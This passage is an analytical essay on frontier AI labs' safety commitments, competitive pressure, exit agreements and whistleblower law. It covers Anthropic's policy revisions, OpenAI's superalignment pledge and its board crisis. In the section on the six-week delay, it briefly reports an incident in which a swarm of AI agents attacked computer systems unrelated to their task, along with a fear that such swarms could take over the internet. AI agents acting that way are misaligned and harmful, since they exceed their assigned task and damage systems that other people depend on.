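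Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes what might happen if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards. The least careful companies "would set the pace", and the developer that paused would no longer be able to study how to make AI safe.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) adds a more hopeful argument, which he calls the race to the top. A leading company that behaves responsibly shows rivals that it can be done, and competition for staff and customers then pushes them to do the same. As part of this strategy, Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done this. Anthropic therefore has a safety reason, as well as a commercial one, to be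 the lab people most want to join.

Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz makes this his main objection in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), arguing that rivals follow Anthropic towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. This is worthwhile only if the practices are good enough, and Mowshowitz thinks they fall far short. He also worries that applicants praise whatever practice will make them look like a good cultural fit, which would mislead rivals about what attracts people.

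Some invented numbers show what the disagreement depends on. Suppose things go well 80% of the time if Anthropic builds superintelligence first and 60% of the time if a rival does. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), used roughly these figures to argue that stopping alone would be a bad bet. If Anthropic stops, the chance of a good outcome is 60%. If it stays and has a 40% chance of winning, the overall chance is

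0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 60% = 68%

Staying is better by eight percentage points, unless Anthropic's presence speeds up the race enough to lower everyone's chances by more than that. The calculation also assumes that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, which the founders of any lab are likely to believe about their own lab.

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that its benefits are great, and he believes that people can build it safely. "If we ever came to believe differently, we would stop," he writes. This is a better argument against one company pausing than against everyone pausing together. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the view of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. The group wants AI research to pause as soon as possible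 while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China, and to resume slowly if the talks fail. Much of the disagreement between Lifland and Amodei is about how hard the safety problem is. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, whereas Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce it.

### OpenAI's promise to its safety team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out, within four years, how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. Sutskever and another researcher, Jan Leike, led it. OpenAI pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured, and invited researchers to apply. The pledge didn't cover computing power bought later, so if OpenAI's total tripled, for example, the team's share would fall to less than 7%.

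Leike resigned in May 2024, just after Sutskever. He wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time, that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had come second to attractive products. Fortune reported the same month, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. OpenAI dissolved the team, and Leike joined Anthropic before the end of the month.

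OpenAI has not published figures showing how much computing power the team received. But Leike said publicly that it got too little, Fortune's sources agreed, and he gave up a senior job over the dispute. The vision probably explains the pledge, since a company that didn't expect superintelligence would have no reason to reserve a fifth of its computing power for controlling it. Ordinary business pressure can explain why OpenAI didn't keep it, because chips were scarce and ChatGPT's paying customers needed them too.

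### Safety frameworks that depend on rivals

A safety framework sets out which dangerous abilities a lab will test its models for and what precautions it will take if it finds them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

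In its original policy, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The policy also included an exception for rivals' behaviour, and Williams and Freund trace that exception through later versions.

| Version | How rivals' behaviour could change Anthropic's precautions |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe |
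| October 2024 | It might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| February 2026 | It no longer promises to pause; it keeps some modest precautions whatever rivals do, and will add stronger ones if they do too or if it has a clear lead |

OpenAI gave itself similar freedom in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger. OpenAI would judge for itself whether these conditions were met, as with its Charter promise to help a careful rival.

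Under these clauses, a lab judges a model by how much danger it adds rather than by whether it is safe. In its earlier policy, Anthropic reasoned that if a rival had already released something as dangerous, "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Each lab could truthfully say this about its own model while the total risk kept growing. Two labs with such clauses could also take turns lowering their standards, each citing the other.

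Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the 2026 change to *TIME* in an interview that Futurism quotes. He said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training models, and that promises by one company made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that, without regulation, no company could slow down alone, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

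Holden Karnofsky, who helped define transformative AI a decade earlier, led the work on the new policy. His *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* points out that Anthropic had always said it might revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones, although readers could easily think it had bound itself. Anthropic also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model was dangerous, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

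Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably, because they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and they prefer an honest policy to a promise a company will not keep. Anthropic lowered none of its existing precautions and began publishing regular reports on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally. But Williams and Freund think the company is now more likely to release a model that poses unacceptable risks. A pause would have warned the world that something was seriously wrong, whereas few people would notice a report in which Anthropic called the risk too high and carried on.

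Anthropic also raised the threshold at which AI's ability to do AI research calls for extra safeguards. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level once a model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher. Under the July 2026 version, the threshold is reached when models can replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or when AI progress roughly doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automation. Anthropic was already relying heavily on AI for research, and raising the threshold let it automate much more of its work before the strictest requirements applied. The higher threshold is better evidence of a greater tolerance for risk than the removal of the pause promise, which already had a large exception.

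### Safety culture on paper

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the median was 18%. Three of the criteria concern culture: whether leaders commit themselves to managing risk ("tone from the top"), whether attention to risk is part of daily work, and whether staff can safely report problems ("speak-up culture"). The table compares scores on these three criteria with scores for risk treatment, which covers concrete precautions and monitoring.

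| | Anthropic | xAI | Other companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone from the top | 50% | 50% | Amazon and G42 50%; Google DeepMind and Meta 10% |
| Risk culture | 50% | 50% | Nvidia 75%; eight of the twelve companies 10% or less |
| Speak-up culture | 90% | 75% | G42 90%; Microsoft 75%; OpenAI 25% |
| Risk treatment | 41% | 5% | OpenAI 38%; Microsoft 28%; Google DeepMind 27%; Amazon 23%; Meta 20% |

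The scores measure what companies promise in writing, which may differ from what they do. xAI did well on all three cultural criteria but had the lowest score for risk treatment. It received 50% for risk culture partly because it said it might survey employees about future developments in AI. Anthropic received 50% on the same criterion because it requires training in information security, which is useful but has little to do with whether engineers worry about a model's behaviour.

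Anthropic's high score for speak-up culture is better supported. The company promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy, protection from retaliation, and a route to the board if the complaint concerned the official in charge. OpenAI mentioned a whistleblower policy in its framework but did not include a promise not to retaliate.

In scoring Anthropic's tone, Stelling and colleagues gave the company credit for a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed that language in February 2026.

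### Refusing the Pentagon

Three days after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, the US government punished it for refusing to give up two other safety limits. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to let them be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and Amodei said current AI was not reliable enough for such weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon moved to label it a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with military contractors. Within hours, OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon that it said contained similar limits. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

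The Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million, but Anthropic risked losing far more by angering the government. Its refusal is therefore good evidence that it will sometimes take a large commercial risk for a principle. Staff and customers may also have admired the refusal, which would have helped offset any lost business, but Anthropic could hardly have counted on that when it faced the Pentagon's deadline.

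When Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, criticised Anthropic in October 2026, Amodei responded with a list of the company's costly decisions that included this dispute. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the exchange. Calvin had listed nine actions that worried him, among them Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of computing power, its heavy spending on automating AI research, and its remark that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei called the spending ordinary business and admitted that Anthropic could have handled some of the other items better. His own list also included supporting California's AI safety law when regulation was unpopular, blocking many biology questions, delaying a model called Mythos and refusing to sell to Chinese companies. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions were costly, but thinks that other considerations forced Anthropic to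 make several of them.

Most of the items on Amodei's list lost Anthropic money or political support, but few slowed its research. That difference would explain how it could defy the Pentagon and abandon its pause promise in the same week, since only a pause would have threatened its place among the leading labs.

### The six-week delay

In September 2026, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

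Amodei had seen little point in slowing down in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. This is a reasonable argument about research. It also means he came to support a slowdown only after Anthropic had become one of the leading companies, when a coordinated slowdown would help preserve its position.

On 30 November, less than two weeks after its shares began trading, Anthropic took some steps on its own. It postponed the main stage of training its next model from November to January, mostly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the delay might get longer. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safeguards could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic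 is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

Forecasters soon estimated how much time these measures would gain. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, so their estimates are not independent of the project's.

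| Measure | AI Futures Project's median estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later | – |
| 14-day wait, for every new frontier model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later; automation of nearly all office work about 4 weeks later | Superintelligence arrives 37 days later |
| 60-day wait (60–90 days in the AI Futures Project's estimate) | About 2 months later; 3.5–5 months later | 126 days later |

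Lifland thinks 2 to 3 days is slightly too low. Delaying training gains little because research continues in the meantime, and researchers can use what they learn when training starts. A waiting period has a larger effect, but Gould and Bostock point out that researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. None of these measures comes close to the extra year or two Amodei hoped for in September.

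Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and the forecasters can both be right, because a company that releases a product six weeks late may lose customers even if its research falls only a few days behind. RogerDearnaley wrote that safety problems had forced OpenAI to slow down by about the same amount that autumn. If so, Anthropic gave up less of its position than the length of the delay suggests.

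Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. At the company's size, that is a gain of around $100 billion. The delay may not have caused the rise, because rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption were circulating at the same time, but Anthropic had no reason from its share price to regret a short delay.

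Another LessWrong commenter, Archimedes, wondered whether Anthropic had finished training one set of models and would have spent the next six weeks refining them anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out, although a false claim would be risky for a listed company whose employees could expose it. The transfer of staff looks like a firmer commitment. Nolan reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. That second group is about 2% of the company's staff, but probably a much larger share of the people who can train a frontier model.

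Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is much less impressed. He had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After reading about the 14-day wait, he changed the 50 to 85. The comparison is fair if the danger is close and nobody can see it. Amodei would answer that today's models let researchers see some of the danger ahead, and that other labs are also developing frontier models.

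Anthropic did respond to one earlier criticism. Williams and Freund had argued that a company that blames competition for its weaker promises should push harder for regulation that binds everyone. In October Anthropic was still defending a leaked draft bill that would have overridden important parts of state law. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that by the end of November Amodei wanted the government to be able to block dangerous training and said a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" for the states.

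### Whether competition alone would explain these decisions

A company with no view about humanity's future would also give scarce chips to paying customers and avoid promising to stop while its rivals carried on. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a team cuts its precautions if it minds losing, and lost profit is enough to make most companies mind losing. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies said that intense competitive pressure makes it hard to slow down alone.

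Meta's framework supports this explanation. Meta published it in February 2025, months before setting up its superintelligence lab, and promised to stop development only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A model no more dangerous than a rival's might not meet that condition. Meta therefore tied its precautions to what other companies had built, but it did not rely on Anthropic's argument that a careful lab must stay in front.

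The scores from Stelling and colleagues also provide little evidence that a grand vision weakens a company's written precautions. Anthropic and xAI have two of the grandest visions and came first and last for risk treatment. Cohere, which sells AI to businesses and makes more modest claims about the future, had the lowest overall score, at 8%. The comparison is rough because companies with weaker models need fewer precautions.

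Competition explains the Pentagon dispute less well. A company that wanted only to win customers would probably have accepted the government's terms, even if it argued about the details later. It would also have had little reason to promise a pause in 2023, when no rival had done so. Anthropic's vision seems to have made it more cautious in both cases, though its reputation for caution also helps it recruit.

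Anthropic's vision probably raises its tolerance for risk by changing how people inside the company justify decisions. A manager who cancels a safeguard to protect profits has to admit putting profits ahead of safety. If the same manager believes that humanity is safer with Anthropic in the lead, they can justify the cancellation as a safety measure, and a conscientious engineer will find it harder to object. Anthropic used this kind of defence when it dropped its pause promise, arguing that a pause could make the world less safe. Competition alone may have been enough to make Anthropic drop the promise, but without the vision its leaders would have needed a different defence.

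Anthropic plans to publish a policy on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The company also expects to start training its next model that month. Competition alone will not easily explain the policy if it contains a limit that applies even when a rival is ahead, but if every important limit depends on what OpenAI does, Anthropic's stated fear of catastrophe will have added little to what any company would do under the same competition.

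## Contracts, equity and laws that affect speaking out

A lab employee who thinks a decision is dangerous will usually tell a manager first. The employee may miss a promotion as a result or, at worst, lose the job and any unvested shares. Going to the board or a regulator carries similar risks, though some laws now offer protection. Going to the press is riskier, because labs make staff sign confidentiality agreements and can sue people who break them. Someone who resigns first no longer has a job to lose but forfeits unvested shares and, at OpenAI until 2024, could also lose vested ones.

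### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI used to ask departing staff to promise never to criticise the company and never to reveal that they had made this promise. People who refused to sign, or who later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity. The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed these terms in Vox on 17 May 2024.

Employers often offer severance pay in exchange for a departing employee's silence, and an employee who declines keeps everything they have already earned. OpenAI, by contrast, was threatening to take away pay that employees had already earned.

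Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published documents Altman had signed in April 2023, which gave OpenAI broad power to cancel staff equity. His signature doesn't prove that he knew, because chief executives sign many documents they haven't read closely. But other managers must have known, because OpenAI had been sending departing employees letters that mentioned the threat to their equity, and it gave some of them only seven days to sign.

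On 23 May OpenAI released former employees from the non-disparagement terms, except where both sides had agreed not to criticise each other. OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's equity, but that is not very reassuring, since the threat could have kept people quiet without being carried out. The secrecy had also misled outsiders, who couldn't tell whether former employees were silent because they were content or because they had signed the terms.

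Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement. The New York Times put his equity at about $1.7 million, and he said it made up about 85% of his family's wealth. He expected to lose it all, but OpenAI let him keep it after reversing its policy on departing employees' equity.

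Kokotajlo's refusal is unusually good evidence of conviction, because he gave up a known sum and could not expect to profit from refusing. We can infer little from it about how many colleagues would have done the same. OpenAI's value rose from $86 billion in early 2024 to $852 billion in its August 2026 buyback, so someone with the same stake would now be giving up about $17 million before dilution. Kokotajlo later founded the AI Futures Project, which he could hardly have led under a lifelong ban on criticising OpenAI.

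### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the thirteen were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two were a current and a former employee of Google DeepMind. All four of the current OpenAI employees withheld their names, so the company's reversal had evidently not removed their fear of retaliation. The letter asked labs to commit themselves to four things:

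- They would not use contracts to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested equity.
- They would set up an anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
- They would let staff raise such concerns publicly, as long as they protected trade secrets.
- They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

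Accepting the first demand does a lab little harm beyond some bad publicity. The last is much harder to accept, because an employee may be wrong about the danger or may give useful secrets to a rival. But if a lab rejects it, its staff have no safe way to prove a public warning. Former OpenAI employees still face this problem. They can call the company reckless, but their confidentiality agreements may prevent them from publishing the test results that would support the accusation.

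In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission about OpenAI's agreements. They alleged that the company had made staff give up their right to rewards for reporting wrongdoing and get its consent before speaking to federal regulators. American securities rules forbid companies from obstructing reports of wrongdoing to regulators. OpenAI said its whistleblower policy protected such reports.

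### What other labs ask of people who leave

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements, as its co-founder Sam McCandlish confirmed in July 2024 after a LessWrong user raised the matter. He said the company had never tied the terms to vested equity, was removing them, and would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. That October, Anthropic added a promise to its Responsible Scaling Policy that such terms would not stop people from publicly raising safety concerns or disclosing that the terms exist.

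In March 2025 Meta persuaded an emergency arbitrator to bar Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting her memoir criticizing the company, because of non-disparagement terms in her 2017 severance agreement. The order did not stop her from testifying before a Senate subcommittee a month later. Her book was mostly not about AI, but Meta's AI researchers could see that the company was prepared to enforce such terms.

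Google DeepMind reportedly pays researchers to wait before joining a rival. This affects speech less directly, but someone still on the payroll is probably no freer to criticise the company than any other employee. Little is public about xAI's terms.

### How the sum at risk changes

Whether a person speaks out can depend on how much equity they could lose. Suppose an engineer is three years into a four-year grant now worth $8 million. The engineer owns $6 million of it, and the other $2 million has not vested.

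| Situation | What the engineer could lose by resigning and criticising the lab |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's terms before May 2024 | All $8 million |
| A private lab that cannot cancel vested shares | $2 million, plus any fall in the value of the other $6 million |
| The same lab, after the engineer sells $3 million in a tender offer | $2 million, plus any fall in the value of the remaining $3 million |
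| A listed lab, after the engineer sells every vested share | $2 million |

The unvested $2 million rarely falls to zero, because many technology companies give staff new equity grants every year. Someone who waits for everything to vest before speaking out may therefore wait for as long as they work there.

Tender offers also give a private lab some power over former employees, because the lab decides who may take part. OpenAI's old documents let it exclude former employees from these sales, which could have left them with valuable shares they could not sell. In June 2024, OpenAI said it would treat current and former staff alike.

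A stock market listing removes most of that power. On Anthropic's first day of trading, current and former employees, consultants, and non-founder directors and officers could sell up to 315 million shares, worth about $26 billion at the offering price, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). More shares held by insiders and business partners become saleable on four dates between 15 December and 2 February, and another 1.7 billion shortly after Anthropic reports its 2026 results.

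Until staff can sell their shares, they are exposed to falls in the price. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and ended that week at $88.30. For an employee with 120,000 shares, worth about $10 million at the offering price, the fall was $2.8 million in a few days. The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* describes how employees of Cerebras, a maker of AI chips, who held on to their shares also did badly. The price fell sharply within six months of the company's listing.

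### Whether saleable wealth frees people to speak

An employee who has sold $5 million of shares can afford to lose a job, hire a lawyer and refuse any exit agreement. This is the best reason to expect a stock market listing to lead to more dissent. Selling shares also reduces how much money the employee could lose by issuing a public warning.

But once a company is listed, everyone can also see every day how much bad news lowers its share price. If a public warning lowered Anthropic's share price by 1%, an employee with $10 million of shares would lose $100,000, which they might well accept. Staff as a whole, who hold about $232 billion of shares, would lose $2.3 billion. Colleagues' resentment could therefore discourage an employee from giving a warning more than their own loss would, and selling their own shares would not protect them from it.

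An employee who sells shares because they know of a serious danger the company has not disclosed may also be guilty of insider trading. The employees with the most important warnings could therefore be the least free to protect themselves financially by selling before they speak out.

Hardly any direct evidence shows which effect is stronger. MarketWatch notes that outsiders cannot yet tell how many eligible holders sold on the first day. A few weeks is also too short a time to detect a change in dissent. More than 1,300 lab employees signed a letter calling for a slower pace, which suggests that holding equity they cannot sell does not stop people from speaking about the industry. Anthropic's staff had no public market for their shares when the letter appeared in July. But signing a letter about the whole industry with hundreds of colleagues is much easier than accusing one's own employer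 alone.

### Employee votes and founders' pledges at Anthropic

Anthropic issued its employees special voting shares, known as Class E, which carry votes only on "certain limited matters", according to its prospectus. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, describes these matters as specified protections. An employee who objects to a model's release cannot use a Class E share to call a vote on it.

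The shares may matter more in a dispute over who controls the company. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust that elects most of Anthropic's board. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026), reports that the company's certificate of incorporation before the listing had no provision for other shareholders to overrule the trust. Any such power would have had to come from the trust's own agreement, which is not public.

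If Mowshowitz is right, staff can either protect the trust by refusing to side with the founders or help the founders remove its power. Unlike the trustees, most employees have millions of dollars in Anthropic's shares. If the trustees wanted to stop a profitable model for safety reasons, employees would be voting on their own wealth as well as on the mission. Some would put the mission first, but the rule doesn't protect the trust if most of them don't.

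An individual objector has to persuade the people who already hold power. In October, the members of the board's safety and risk committee were Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The trust had chosen both. But loops notes that the chief executive could break a tie on the board, at least under the rules before the listing. With one of the trust's four seats empty, its three directors could lose to the other three and Amodei's casting vote. The trustees do not manage the company or set its strategy, according to Popular AI, so they can respond to a warning mainly by advising the company or changing directors.

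If the trust employed a safety official who held no Anthropic shares, staff could raise concerns with someone the company could not fire. The official would still need access to the company's models and research to judge whether a warning was right.

The co-founders' pledges to give away most of their shares bear on how willing they are to hear objections. Each owns about 240 million Anthropic shares and has pledged 80% of their equity, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). At the offering price, each founder's pledge is worth about $16 billion and would leave them with about $4 billion. The pledges are voluntary, and the founders can revoke them.

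The founders would lose very little power by keeping these promises. Their single controlling share keeps all its votes however few ordinary shares they own, and each founder could give away 98% of those shares and still have a say in how the controlling share is used. They would also still have a reason to care about the share price, because a 10% fall would take about $1.6 billion from the causes that each founder plans to support. Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares, worth about $70 billion at the offering price, into its own Public Benefit Fund. A founder who wants to do as much good as possible with this money could therefore dislike a damaging disclosure for unselfish reasons.

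### When dangerous conduct is legal

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, recommended clear whistleblower protections as a way to learn more than AI developers choose to disclose. It also identified a gap in existing law, because a developer could seriously endanger the public, or break its own safety policy, without breaking any law. For example, an engineer who revealed that a lab had skipped a voluntary test of whether its model could help with biological weapons might have had no protection.

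California's SB 53, which passed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026, partly closes this gap. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a similar federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, with bipartisan support in May 2025, but it has not become law. In August 2026, the European Union extended its general whistleblower rules to breaches of its AI Act.

| | California's SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | EU rules |
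|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees, and contractors | Workers, contractors, former staff, job applicants and shareholders |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of federal law, a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse that could let someone steal AI technology | A breach of the AI Act |
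| To whom | California's attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate | Federal regulators, the US attorney general, Congress, or a manager | The company, national authorities or EU bodies; in some cases the public |

Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in one of a few specified ways, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon. The law protects only employees responsible for managing risk, which leaves out most people at a lab. An engineer who builds models and notices that a colleague has falsified a safety test may not qualify, though the colleague who ran the test probably does. Other California law would still protect the engineer for reporting a crime or other breach of law.

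Large developers can now be fined for breaking their own published safety frameworks, so an employee with protection under SB 53 can report a broken promise as a breach of law. This narrows the gap that Bommasani and colleagues' report identified. But a lab can also reduce what its staff may report by promising less. In January 2026, an Anthropic employee could have reported a failure to pause as a breach of the company's policy, but not after the company removed its promise to pause in February.

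The federal bill would help more people, and they could not sign its protections away. Employees who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and later to a federal court, and could win reinstatement and double their lost pay. But the bill requires a "substantial and specific" danger, which is hard to demonstrate when a model has not yet harmed anyone. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests a lower standard for a hypothetical government-run AI project, under which a whistleblower would need only a reasonable belief that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely. That standard would suit uncertain dangers better, though it would also protect more people who turned out to be wrong.

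European law closes more of the gap. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring a grave danger can itself be illegal. Whistleblowers may also go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent, which comes close to meeting the Right to Warn letter's last demand. But these rules mainly help staff in Europe. An engineer in San Francisco can send a report to the EU's AI Office but could hardly count on a European court to stop an American employer from retaliating.

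Anthropic's listing also brought its staff under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders to a manager, a federal agency or Congress. If Anthropic misled investors about the safety of its models, an employee could report that as a securities matter even if the underlying conduct broke no safety law. The detailed warnings in the prospectus give staff more statements to check against what they see at work. OpenAI's staff can also report securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but because the company is private, they mostly lack this protection for internal complaints.

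### Company policies and self-censorship

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy, called the Raising Concerns Policy, in October 2024. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, found that OpenAI was the only leading lab to have published its policy in full. OpenAI's low score for speak-up culture was based on its safety framework rather than this policy. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains its promises to staff who report problems.

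SB 53 now requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to give the staff it covers an anonymous channel for reports. Developers must give monthly updates to the person who made a report and brief directors every quarter. They do not have to publish their policies, so outsiders may still be unable to compare them.

Many employees keep quiet even when they have such a channel. In a 2003 study, Frances Milliken and colleagues interviewed 40 employees in several industries, and 85% recalled at least one important problem they had felt unable to raise with a boss. They often feared being seen as troublemakers or thought speaking up would change nothing. None of them worked at an AI lab, but neither reason depends on a contract, so new exit terms would not remove it.

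Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, propose that independent firms check whether labs follow their own safety frameworks, partly by interviewing staff. They warn that employees may censor themselves in these interviews, but cite a 2005 study by Tynan for the possibility that staff will tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior managers. Homewood and colleagues also expect legal teams to supervise parts of a review, so how openly staff speak probably depends largely on who else is in the room and who can read the notes.

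These reviews have the same limit as SB 53, because the reviewing firm checks whether a lab follows its framework but does not judge whether the framework is good enough. An employee who thinks the rules are too weak needs someone with the authority to change them. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a dissent channel that has to resolve disagreements as well as record them. A representative would argue the employee's case so that the employee could stay anonymous. A lab could adopt this without a new law, but colleagues in a small research team might still guess who had objected.

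## Safety objections by staff since 2020

Anthropic grew out of a disagreement at OpenAI. Dario Amodei announced in December 2020 that he was leaving the company, and about a dozen colleagues left around the same time, including his sister Daniela, the policy director Jack Clark and the researcher Chris Olah. Many had worked on safety or policy. They shared OpenAI's mission but disagreed with its leaders about how to pursue it.

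When Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI in 2020, the company wished them well and said their new project would probably focus more on research than on products. The departing staff didn't publicly accuse OpenAI of endangering anyone. Amodei has since denied that they left over its deal with Microsoft. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that there is little point in arguing with someone else's vision, and that people who disagree should pursue their own with colleagues they trust.

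The OpenAI staff who left to found Anthropic chose what Albert Hirschman called "exit" (leaving) over "voice" (objecting from within). OpenAI lost many of the people best placed to object to its later decisions, such as releasing ChatGPT less than two years afterwards, and gained a competitor. Anthropic's defenders point out that other companies have followed it in adopting safety frameworks, while its critics say it has pushed everyone to build faster. Both are probably right, but nobody has measured which effect is larger.

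### OpenAI's board crisis

On 17 November 2023 four members of OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Sutskever, the technology executives Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher. As the board of a non-profit, it had a duty to the organisation's mission but not to investors.

It is unclear how far safety concerns motivated the OpenAI board's removal of Sam Altman. Emmett Shear, whom the board appointed as interim chief executive, said it had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. A law firm that reviewed the removal concluded in March 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown of trust. But Helen Toner, a former director, said in May 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. Safety seems to have been one reason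 the directors distrusted him, though they never publicly named a dangerous product or decision.

Within three days of the dismissal, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Microsoft had offered them all jobs. The signers accused the board of undermining the mission and wrote that the directors had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Both sides were appealing to the same Charter. The directors had the stronger case on this point, because OpenAI says in the Charter that its main duty is to humanity.

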